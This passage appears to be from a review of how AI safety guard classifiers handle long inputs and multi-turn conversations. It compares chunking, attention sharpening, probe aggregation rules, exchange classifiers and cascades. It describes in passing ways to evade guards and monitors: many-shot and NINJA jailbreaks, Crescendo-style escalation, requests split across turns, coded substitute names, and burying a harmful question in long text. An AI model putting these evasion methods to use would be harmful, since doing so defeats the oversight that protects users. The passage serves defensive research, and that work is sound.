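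In *LongGuard*, however, recall was about two to four points higher with related filler than with random filler. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard model sensitive to risk. Another possible explanation is that an article about explosives raises the harm score of any text near it, which would also increase false alarms on harmless samples. The published comparison covers only harmful samples, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

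### Tests on naturally long inputs

The main limitation of *LongGuard* is that its inputs are synthetic. Each is one complete sample surrounded by unrelated text. In a real prompt, harmful content may be spread throughout, and in a real conversation, earlier turns are usually relevant to later ones.

In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested the kNNGuard classifier using prompts that were long to begin with. kNNGuard stores a language model's activations for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts, then scores a new prompt by the labels of the stored prompts with the most similar activations. When the stored prompts had at most 256 tokens, its average AUC across two language models was 0.742 on new prompts of that length and 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Changing the classification threshold could not recover this loss.

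A large part of the problem was that the guard had been comparing long texts with short ones, because storing long examples for comparison with long prompts raised the AUC to 0.722. Dilution was therefore not the main reason. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the AUC further, to 0.828.

The second gain may not come from curing dilution, because the harmful content in these prompts was not confined to one place. A separate text encoder reached an AUC of between 0.81 and 0.88 from a single 256-token excerpt, whether it came from the beginning, the middle or the end. For prompts like these, reading any short part would have worked better than the original method did on the whole prompt. *LongGuard* therefore probably overstates the loss for prompts that are harmful throughout. It is a better model of one dangerous request in a long, otherwise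 ordinary conversation.

Ronchetti also found a case in which truncation could be mistaken for dilution. In a test of whether an answer agreed with a retrieved passage, the encoder's 256-token limit cut the question and the answer from every long input. The encoder scored close to chance on those inputs, but it did no better on short inputs that weren't truncated, so truncation wasn't the only problem.

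*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors of AI agents, using generated records of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had the information they needed, their average performance declined smoothly with length, but no single model followed this average pattern. Two of the seven fell from nearly perfect on short records to barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short records did not predict the drop. Results on short text also did not predict the gap between WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard on long text, which grew from three points at 256 words to 69 points at 32,768.

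Developers therefore have to measure how length affects the guard they use. They should place the same harmful and harmless samples in ordinary traffic of several lengths, at the position where the target message normally appears. They should then compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate and count unreadable outputs separately. Two more runs, one with meaningless padding and one with repeated samples, would show whether any loss of recall comes from the filler's content, the amount of filler or the total length.

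### Splitting the text or sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that require no retraining. Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece separately, and flags the whole input if the guard classifies any piece as unsafe. The harmful text then makes up a much larger share of the piece that contains it than of the whole input.

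Attention-head sharpening keeps the input whole and changes the 1% to 10% of the guard's heads that best pick out harmful text. It divides their scores by a number τ below 1 before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between tokens. In the earlier example, τ = 0.5 would raise the ratio from 20 to 400 and the harmful text's share of attention among 30,000 filler tokens from 3% to 40%.

The researchers used 70% of their benchmark to choose settings for both methods, with separate settings for different input lengths and for prompts and replies. The unmodified guard runs first, and an "unsafe" verdict from it is final. The table gives averages over six guards. Its first row uses the remaining 30% of the benchmark, and the next two use other collections of replies, which the researchers lengthened with Wikipedia text. The attack sets contain no harmless inputs. Many-shot jailbreaks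 place many examples of harmful exchanges before the real request, while NINJA attacks hide a request in harmless generated text.

| Measure | Unmodified guard | Chunked detection | Head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, *LongGuard* benchmark | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| F1, lengthened Qwen3Guard test | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| F1, lengthened ReasoningShield test | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Unsafe recall, many-shot jailbreaks | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
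| Unsafe recall, NINJA attacks | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| False-positive rate, *LongGuard* benchmark | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 256 words, relative to one pass | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one pass | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Chunking gained an average of 22 points across the five test sets, and sharpening gained 13. Chunking's advantage was largest at 32,768 words, where the unmodified guards did worst. Their F1 there was 40, compared with 56 for the best sharpening setting and 78 for the best chunk size.

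The F1 scores make both remedies look better than they are, because about 58% of the inputs in the *LongGuard* benchmark are harmful. A guard that flagged every input would score about 73, well above the unmodified guards and only three points below sharpening. In real traffic, where harm is rare, the false-positive rate matters more. Chunking raised that rate by 12.5 points, or 12,500 extra false alarms per 100,000 harmless inputs, because the guard checks each piece separately and can raise a false alarm on any of them.

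The gains from chunking also varied widely between guards. NemotronGuardV3 improved by 40 points, Qwen3Guard by less than two and PolyGuard not at all. More than half of the average gain on many-shot jailbreaks came from one guard, YuFeng-XGuard. Without chunking, it caught only 11% of these jailbreaks because the examples in the prompt disrupted its output format, so chunking helped it mostly by fixing the format.

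Sharpening takes less computation at long lengths and causes fewer extra false alarms, but it requires access to the guard's internal computations, so it can't be used on guards available only through a company's interface. It also depends on choosing the right heads. When Gao and colleagues sharpened attention throughout a model, even slightly, the model answered questions less accurately. They suggest that a model trained with ordinary attention doesn't adapt well to the change.

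Chunking works on any guard, but it removes context that some verdicts depend on. *LongGuard* can't measure how much this hurts accuracy, because its samples keep their labels from short-text benchmarks whatever filler surrounds them. The best chunk size for most lengths was 128 words. In a real conversation, a chunk that short could include "Put it in his coffee before he sits down" but leave out the earlier mention of a bet that makes it harmless. It could also miss the threat in "Do it tonight" if the speaker's grudge came up in a different chunk.

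## Detecting harm spread over several turns

Chunked detection works when a short passage is harmful by itself, but some conversations contain no such passage. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how late a certain gym stays open, which exit leads to the car park, and whether anyone staffs the desk after ten. Each question is ordinary, but if the user began by complaining that his former girlfriend trains there and has blocked his number, the questions together look like preparation for following her. A classifier that reads only the latest message cannot detect this pattern.

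Some people exploit this weakness with multi-turn jailbreaks, which use several messages to get an AI system to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In 2024, Mark Russinovich and colleagues described an early automated version called Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

Evidence of harm can appear in different parts of a conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that read both images and text, includes conversations that move from harmless to suspicious to harmful, and others in which the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks neutral-looking questions. A user may also split one request into fragments, or set up a code in the prompt that makes the reply look innocent. But a classifier doesn't always need to read all of a long conversation. If a user includes one openly dangerous request in twenty turns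 of small talk, that message alone is enough for a correct verdict.

### The same detector with and without history

The most useful experiments change only what the detector reads. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this for requests divided across turns. Their detector encodes a text and flags it if the encoding is closer to those of typical harmful examples than to those of typical harmless ones. The test set had 896 conversations. In the harmful ones, the user spread a disguised request over several messages, and some of the harmless ones used alarming words for an innocent purpose. The detector flagged a conversation if it flagged any turn.

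| Detector reads | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | 36 of 568 | 168 of 328 | 77.2% |
| All user messages so far | 24 of 568 | 72 of 328 | 89.3% |

Adding conversation history reduced both kinds of error. Part of the gain probably comes from the format, because the researchers trained the detector and set its threshold on complete requests written as single prompts. As messages accumulate, they look more like those prompts than a lone fragment does. A detector trained on fragments might have gained less from history. A second classifier built on the same encoder flagged every conversation, with or without history, so the threshold set on complete prompts did not separate harmful conversations from harmless ones.

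Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, mostly found the opposite with a detector called GradSafe. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after the user's text and computes the gradient, which describes how the language model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector measures how closely a new text's gradient matches the average for known harmful prompts.

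The researchers scored windows of one or more consecutive user messages and took the highest score in each conversation. They compared 537 jailbreak conversations written by people with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They also tested 149 successful jailbreaks that a language model produced by gradual escalation. The table gives the AUC for GradSafe on two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

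| User messages scored together | Llama, human-written attacks | Qwen, human-written attacks | Llama, automated escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 | 0.301 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 |

On Llama, single messages gave the best results against human-written attacks. Their advantage over the full history was wider in conversations with at least seven user turns, where the AUC was 0.862 for single messages and 0.741 for the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution. Dilution doesn't explain the results on Qwen, where the full history did best, although no setting there was accurate enough to be useful.

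With automated escalation, most of the AUCs are below 0.5, so the attacks usually scored as safer than harmless conversations. A likely cause is that GradSafe reads only the user's messages. In these attacks those messages stay neutral and formal, and the harmful content typically first appears in the chatbot's reply, so adding more user messages doesn't supply that evidence. The scoring rule may also contribute, because the attacks averaged only three user turns, while most of the harmless conversations were longer and so had more windows in which to reach a high score. But it probably isn't the main cause, since the full-history score uses a single window and was almost as low.

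Language models used as guards also seem to gain little from a full transcript. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on either the whole conversation or only its last five turns. F1 was lower with the whole conversation than with the last five turns for Llama Guard 4 (0.42 vs. 0.51), GPT-5 nano (0.58 vs. 0.65) and Granite Guardian (0.65 vs. 0.67). Qwen3Guard scored 0.51 either way. Half of the jailbreaks in the test had seven turns or fewer, so the five-turn window often left out very little. The comparison reports only F1, so it is unclear whether the longer input caused more missed attacks or more false alarms.

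### Judging a reply together with its prompt

There is better evidence for giving a classifier a much shorter piece of history, the prompt that led to the reply. Anthropic's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to evade these classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through a long, harmless text so that the prompt classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model use innocent names for dangerous substances, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt.

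The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. This also helps detect a harmful request split across several questions, because the model often puts the fragments back together in its reply. The developers reused their prompt classifier without training it specifically on exchanges.

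They then paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight test questions.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The rate of discoveries was half as high with the exchange classifier, but this difference could be due to chance because the system accounted for only two of the 15 discoveries. If both systems were equally easy to break, a count that low would occur about one time in four. Two later systems that also judge exchanges had similarly low rates, with six discoveries in about 767,000 attempts. With these included, a result this low would occur by chance about one time in twenty. However, the later systems also used newer classifiers,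 and the researchers had changed the questions and rewards, which could also explain the lower rates.

The first two systems differed in more than context. The old reply classifier was a smaller model than the one that now reads replies, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters little, but the larger classifier could account for some of the gain. Running the larger classifier on replies alone would have been a fairer test.

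The fall in refusals is also encouraging, because it suggests the exchange classifier didn't resist attacks simply by blocking more messages. Adding a prompt is also safer than adding an arbitrary earlier turn, because the reply is an answer to the prompt.

### Compact summaries of a conversation

A prompt and its reply may still not be enough to detect harm that builds up slowly. Several detectors therefore process each turn separately and combine the results, which avoids rereading the conversation as one long text.

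DeepContext, the system that Albrethsen and colleagues built, carries a running state from turn to turn. A BERT encoder first turns the user's latest message into a list of numbers. A small network then updates a state of 2,048 numbers that represents the conversation so far:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate state.

The candidate state depends on both the new message and the old state. For each message, the network computes a value z between 0 and 1 for every number in the state. The closer z is to 1, the more the network replaces the stored number with the candidate. A final classifier reads both the state and the latest message, so it can detect an openly harmful request directly from the message.

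The developers trained DeepContext on about 437,000 conversations, a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best alternatives, Granite Guardian and Llama Prompt Guard 2. DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, while Granite Guardian caught 57%. Their false-positive rates, calculated from the published precision, were about 3.5% and 3% respectively, so a lower threshold for flagging conversations doesn't explain the difference.

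It is less clear that the running state explains DeepContext's advantage. DeepContext also scored 0.98 on a test of single prompts, where there is no history to remember, while the best alternative scored 0.88. So at least some of its advantage comes from better training on jailbreaks. Its training and test conversations also shared several sources, although no individual conversation appeared in both. Albrethsen and colleagues did not train the same encoder on full transcripts or test DeepContext with its memory switched off.

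A larger experiment does isolate the effect of part of the design. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that encodes each turn separately, with a marker for the speaker, and keeps up to 24 turns. A second network compares the turn summaries and can also use individual words. The researchers trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They also trained simpler versions with the same encoder.

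| How the detector combines turns | Unsafe recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Looks back at words only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Compares turn summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Does both | 92.1% | 2.8% |

All four versions receive the same turns, so their results differ because of how they use those turns. Averaging gives a decisive turn the same weight as any other. Comparing the summaries lets the system detect an escalation, and checking the words removes many of the false alarms that the comparison causes.

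The full version also did better than Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The published F1 scores are 0.94 for the detector and 0.87 for Claude, but Claude's precision and recall imply 0.84. Unlike Claude, the detector was trained on this kind of data. The researchers generated more than half of the test jailbreaks themselves but only about 15% of the harmless conversations, and much of the training data came from similar sources, so a detector that had learned to recognise the generated text would have an advantage.

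Hu and colleagues' "Concatenation" baseline uses a different model from their detector, Llama 3.3, and reads only the last four turns. It caught 36% of the jailbreaks, but they did not test their detector's encoder on full transcripts, so this result is little evidence of how well a trained encoder could do with the whole text. About one in eight of the jailbreaks are harmless conversations with a single adversarial message inserted. They do not break down the results by type of attack, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from detecting harm that is spread across turns.

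### Full transcripts against shortened ones

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) makes the comparison that the other two experiments lack. Kim trained three guard models on full dialogues and, separately, on shortened versions that kept only the user's messages, formatted as bullet points, numbered items or lines of computer code. The training set had 779 conversations averaging about eleven user turns. The test used 2,037 dialogues from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. Shortening cut their average length from about 3,100 tokens to between 173 and 288. The table gives unsafe recall, averaged over three training runs.

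| Guard model | Full dialogue | Bullet points | Numbered list | Code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The headline result is Qwen3Guard's 39-point gain with bullet points, but it was the only gain in nine comparisons. Bullet points and numbered lists contain the same messages, so the 60-point gap between them on Qwen3Guard must come from how the model learned to handle the format, not from the information in the history. Such chance effects of format are likely with only 779 training conversations.

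Kim also reports no false-positive rate for the main test. A smaller test did include 93 harmless conversations. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them and caught 98% of the attacks, but Kim gives no result for full dialogues on that test. Two of the three guards therefore had higher recall on the full dialogue than on any shortened version, but Kim's results don't show whether the full dialogue also caused more false alarms.

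Kim points out that shortening the conversation history removes the chatbot's replies, which may show that the chatbot has begun to comply with a harmful request. The automated attacks on GradSafe show why these replies matter. A shortened history would need to keep at least the parts of the replies that later messages depend on.

### Risk in mental-health conversations

Multi-turn harm can occur without an attacker. A user who writes "I've finally sorted everything out" may have tidied their flat or may be preparing for suicide. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard for mental-health chatbots that judges each user message together with the preceding conversation. The guard separates messages that need an urgent response from those that a therapist would ordinarily discuss, such as past trauma or the metaphor "I'm drowning in work".

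Clinical psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the user messages. The annotators saw the earlier conversation but not the chatbot's next reply, so they judged each message on the same information a guard would have. They labelled 3.7% of the messages unsafe. The table shows how many harmless messages each guard would flag at a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe ones.

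| Guard model | AUC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.953 | 15.0% |

MindGuard is a version of Qwen3Guard with further training on 5,812 synthetic messages, so comparing the two shows the benefit of specialised training. The comparison doesn't show whether the history helped, because the researchers did not run either model on the messages without it. The test set also contains only about 42 unsafe messages, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 2.4 points.

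In simulated conversations, the smaller MindGuard model reduced the share of crises that a chatbot failed to respond to from 25.1% to 7.6%. This is evidence that the guard as a whole is useful. To show that the conversation history contributed to the improvement, Farinhas and colleagues would need to repeat the evaluation without the history, particularly on messages whose label changes when read in context.

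### When a hostile history makes a harmless reply look unsafe

A classifier that takes earlier suspicious messages into account can wrongly flag harmless later ones. Suppose a user asks for a dangerous recipe five times, the chatbot refuses each time, and the user then asks for help with a spreadsheet. The conversation contains attempted misuse, so labeling the whole conversation "harmful" may be right. But the reply about the spreadsheet is harmless, so a classifier that blocks it makes an error at the turn level.

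The running state in DeepContext shows how this could happen. If one number in the state stands for suspicion, starts at 1, and z is 0.2 at every later turn, the number is still about 0.33 after five turns that add no suspicion. This slow decay helps if the user returns to the harmful request, but it keeps raising the scores of harmless messages if the user has changed the subject. Training can teach the network to raise z when the subject changes, but only if the training data contains conversations that begin badly and become harmless.

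This error can also distort research on how chatbots behave. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open models each answer a persistent adversarial user, played by another copy of the same model. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

| Chatbot's reply | Share of replies labelled safe, by model and request |
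|---|---|
| 1st | 85% to 100% |
| 6th | 38% to 61% |
| 51st | 15% to 44% |

The chatbots may really have become less safe, since their earlier concessions stayed in the conversation and could have encouraged further ones. But Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the conversation's increasingly hostile content may influence a judge that reads all of it. They mention comparing verdicts on the full context with verdicts on the current turn alone, but give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the decline is due to the chatbots' behaviour and how much to the judge.

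The share of the adversarial user's messages that the judge labelled safe generally rose over the conversation, and stayed around or above half for much of the later part. This suggests that the judge was not simply labelling everything late in the conversation as unsafe. But it may treat users and chatbots differently, and a message that looks safe may still pursue the original aim. Scoring the replies without the earlier messages would not resolve this either, because "Yes, double it" could be dangerous medical advice or a cooking tip.

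A direct test would place replies that people have judged harmless in every setting, such as plain refusals, after both a hostile conversation and an ordinary one of the same length. The number of extra flags after the hostile conversation would measure this error. The test should also include harmful replies after both conversations, because a guard that has learned to associate hostile requests with refusals may miss a reply that complies.

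Later harm can also make an earlier, reasonable reply look bad in hindsight. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) instructs its automatic judge not to penalise a reasonable reply for information that appeared later, but to update its assessment once a new risk becomes visible. The MindGuard training data is at some risk of hindsight error because the language model that labelled it saw all of a user's messages at once, including later ones, although it was instructed to classify each message by its own content.

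Cunningham and colleagues deal with this problem when training their activation probes. Their labels cover whole exchanges, but the probes must score a reply while the model is still writing it. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the estimated probability of harm for that opening towards 50%. The researchers instead weight each position's training error in proportion to exp(score/τ), with τ set to 1. If the opening scores −4 and a later harmful passage scores 2, each position in the harmful passage gets e⁶, or about 400, times as much weight. The probe can then learn from the harmful passage without scoring the opening as harmful.

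### Matching the history to the harm

The amount of history a classifier receives should depend on where the evidence is likely to be. The current message is usually enough to detect open danger, and using it alone gave GradSafe its best results on Llama 3.1. Detecting a coded reply also requires the prompt. If a request is split into fragments, the classifier needs all the user's messages so far, because a fixed window fails if the fragments are further apart than its length. Detecting gradual escalation requires the chatbot's replies too, since the user may build on them without repeating anything harmful. It is clinically plausible that history helps in mental-health conversations, but the MindGuard results don't test this.

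For short exchanges, giving the classifier the prompt and reply together has the best evidence from real use. For longer conversations, the most promising approach is to encode each turn separately and give the classifier the turns in sequence, with the speakers marked and the original words still available. The comparison by Hu and colleagues supports this approach over averaging the turns. We don't yet know whether it also beats using a full transcript, because neither Hu and colleagues nor Albrethsen and colleagues trained the same encoder on full transcripts.

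A developer can test which form of input works best for a particular system by training one model on the same conversations in four forms: the latest message, the latest exchange, the full transcript and the separately encoded turns. The developer should set the thresholds so that all four versions have the same false-positive rate on real harmless conversations. Synthetic conversations can be badly misleading. In the GradSafe experiment, a threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of those from WildChat. The developer should also report recall separately for fragments, escalation, coded replies and single harmful messages, because the version that is best at detecting one may be the worst at detecting another.

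## Combining scores across a long conversation

A detector that scores tokens, chunks or turns separately must combine those scores into a single verdict, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the scores themselves. Kramár and colleagues used a linear probe to look for requests for help with cyberattacks in very long inputs. When the probe averaged its token scores, it missed 99% of these requests. Using the highest short-term average instead reduced that to 2%, but raised the false alarm rate on long harmless inputs from 0.5% to 14%.

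### The arithmetic of the rules

Suppose a probe gives each token a score, positive for harmful and negative for harmless, and flags the input if the combined score is above zero. Each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores +4, and every other token scores −1.

| Rule | Formula | Result for 200 tokens | Result for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ sⱼ / n | +0.25 | −0.99 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ | +3.35 | −0.76 |
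| Maximum | max sⱼ | +4 | +4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of any k neighbouring tokens | +4 | +4 |

The mean of the short input is (50 × 4 − 150) / 200, or +0.25, so the probe flags it. In the long input, the same passage is a quarter of one per cent of the text and raises the mean by only 0.0125, compared with 1.25 in the short input. Lowering the threshold would help little, because the means of harmless texts probably differ from one another by more than 0.0125.

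An attention-weighted mean lets the probe learn how much each token should count. In the table, as in the earlier example of an attention head, each harmful token has 20 times the weight of a harmless one. This weighting again delays dilution but does not prevent it.

If a classifier scores a conversation by its highest token score, harmless text cannot lower the result, but every extra token adds another chance of an accidental high score. Suppose harmless token scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier flags any input with a token score above 2.5. Only about one harmless token in 4,300 exceeds this threshold, yet the classifier flags 4.5% of harmless inputs with 200 tokens and 99% of those with 20,000.

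Rolling means reduce this problem by averaging neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum. With a ten-token window, a single stray +4 among scores of −1 gives a mean of −0.5 and raises no alarm, while the 50-token passage still reaches +4. The method depends on the harmful tokens being close together. If no window contained more than one of them, the maximum mean would also be −0.5.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use a running average that needs only one stored number:

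rₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·rₜ₋₁,

and take its highest value. They set α to 0.5, which worked best in early tests. Half the weight then falls on the newest token, so a stray +4 after a run of −1 scores lifts the average to +1.5. This is the rule behind the 14% of false alarms in the Google experiment, and its short memory may be part of the reason.

### Flagging an input if any chunk is harmful

The rule for chunked detection, which Chen and colleagues used to counter dilution, is a maximum over chunks, and its false alarms grow in the same way. If a guard wrongly flags a share p of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs with at least one false alarm among N chunks is

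1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 1% and 64 chunks, this is 47%.

Errors in the same conversation are rarely independent. A guard that wrongly flags one passage of a chat about hunting will probably flag the next one too, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer conversations. If the guard always gave all 64 chunks the same verdict, only 1% of harmless conversations would raise an alarm. For a case in between, suppose 2% of harmless conversations are on sensitive subjects, where the guard flags 40% of chunks, and it flags 0.2% of chunks in the rest. The average is still about 1% per chunk, but about 14% of conversations raise an alarm.

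Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms increase with the number of chunks. With 512-word chunks, the average false-positive rate of six guards rose from 14% for one chunk to 35% for 64. With 64-word chunks, it reached 75% for 512 chunks. If errors had been independent at 14% per chunk, practically every 64-chunk input would have triggered a false alarm. The measured rate was lower partly because errors on different chunks were dependent, and partly because most chunks held only pre-screened filler. Ordinary conversations aren't screened this way, so their false alarms could increase faster.

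A developer who wants at most 1% of harmless inputs to raise a false alarm can divide that figure by the number of chunks. For 64 chunks, this gives a threshold that only 0.016% of harmless chunks exceed. The 1% limit then holds even if errors on different chunks are related, but the threshold may be much stricter than necessary and cause the classifier to miss more harmful inputs.

### Google's probes on long and multi-turn inputs

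Kramár and colleagues compared many of these rules on the same task, monitoring Gemini 2.5 Flash using activations from the middle of the network. Their training set had about 3,200 prompts, almost all short and single-turn, with only 41 multi-turn attacks. For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They set the thresholds without any long inputs.

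The long harmless inputs were real coding questions that the researchers padded with software repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Synthetic multi-turn attacks began innocently and became openly malicious. Their harmless look-alikes discussed cybersecurity in much the same way but never became malicious.

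The attention probes in the table have several heads, each with its own weights and scores, and add up the heads' results. A maximum rule takes the highest token score in each head.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% |
| Linear probe, maximum of running average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 75% |
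| Attention probe, weighted mean | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3% |
| Same, with long inputs in training | 1% | 1.2% | 29% | 5% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time only | 0% | 44% | 3% | 70% |
| Maximum in training and testing, 20 heads | 0% | 82% | 21% | 10% |
| Attention probe, maximum of rolling means | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |

On long inputs, the results closely match the arithmetic. Both means missed nearly all the attacks, and two of the maximum rules caught every attack but flagged a large share of harmless inputs. Rolling means over ten tokens avoided both failures, although the probe was not trained on any long inputs.

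Some of the false alarms came from the choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues later cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth, which favours higher thresholds. False alarms on long harmless inputs fell from 44% to 4% for one maximum-based probe and from 82% to 23% for the other, and both still caught about 98% or more of the long attacks. But the same thresholds applied to short inputs, where the share of missed attacks rose from 8% to 24% and from 10% to 18%, respectively. A separate threshold for long inputs might have given most of the benefit without missing more short attacks. The new weights may also have changed which of the 100 versions the researchers kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole improvement.

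No rule did well on the multi-turn conversations. Most classifiers that missed few attacks also flagged many look-alikes, and without an AUC for these conversations it is hard to tell whether any rule separates attacks from look-alikes better or just flags more of both. The rolling-means probe was slightly worse on both multi-turn measures than the probe that had flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. Such small differences mean little because, judging from the percentages, there were only 61 look-alikes, so one conversation changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The probes also had only 41 multi-turn attacks to train on, which gave them few examples of escalation to learn from.

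Adding long inputs to the training data cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1%, so a weighted mean can work on long inputs if it is trained on them. The training cost 22 times as much, because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory and the software had to keep moving them in and out. That is a significant expense for a company testing thousands of designs. For an operator whose longest conversations run to a few thousand tokens, long training examples should be much cheaper and are probably the better investment.

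Kramár and colleagues also had a language model write and revise about 2,500 probe designs, keeping those that scored best. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value across the tokens. It missed 5% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs. But the search used some long inputs to compare designs, so this is weaker evidence that a rule can handle long inputs without any long examples.

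### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every input and an expensive one on selected cases. In Google's version, the probe clears inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The study reports sending 8% of inputs to the second stage in one place and about 3% in another. The accuracy advantage is uncertain because the error margins overlap and the researchers used test results to choose the best operating points.

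A cascade can outperform its second stage if the two classifiers make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found this with probes for high-stakes conversations. They sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination did better than the probe alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. Alone, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. As a first stage, it could run at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, because a false alarm there uses some computation but does not block a user.

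Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost per input as

total cost = C₁ + f·C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that reaches the second. In their illustrative figures, a probe costs 0.1% as much as the largest classifier. If 5% of traffic goes on to that classifier, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running it on everything.

The saving depends on most traffic never reaching the second stage, so the cascade can't catch attacks that the first stage passes as safe. If the first stage passes 30% of attacks, overall recall cannot exceed 70%, however good the language model is. If the first stage averages its scores, most brief attacks in long inputs would never reach the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers may find it easier to fool the weaker classifier, so good results on a fixed test set don't establish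 that a cascade is robust.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a cascade on real Anthropic traffic, putting a probe in front of an exchange classifier, which scores a reply together with its prompt. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial in December 2025, the system scored users' traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs alone, and Anthropic estimates the extra computation at about 1%.

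This probe also averages its scores before it flags an exchange. During training, the researchers smoothed the scores over a 16-token window so that one spurious token could not get a whole exchange flagged. In use, they replaced the window with a running average. On a collection of jailbreaks, removing either the smoothing or the weighted training error described earlier let more attacks through. The researchers had cut those exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about inputs as long as Google's.

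The second stage may also be less accurate on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model given the same detection prompt, missed 55% of the long attacks. Sending the language model the highest-scoring passage and the turns around it may work better than sending the entire input, though none of these studies tests that.

### Brief passages and harm that builds up

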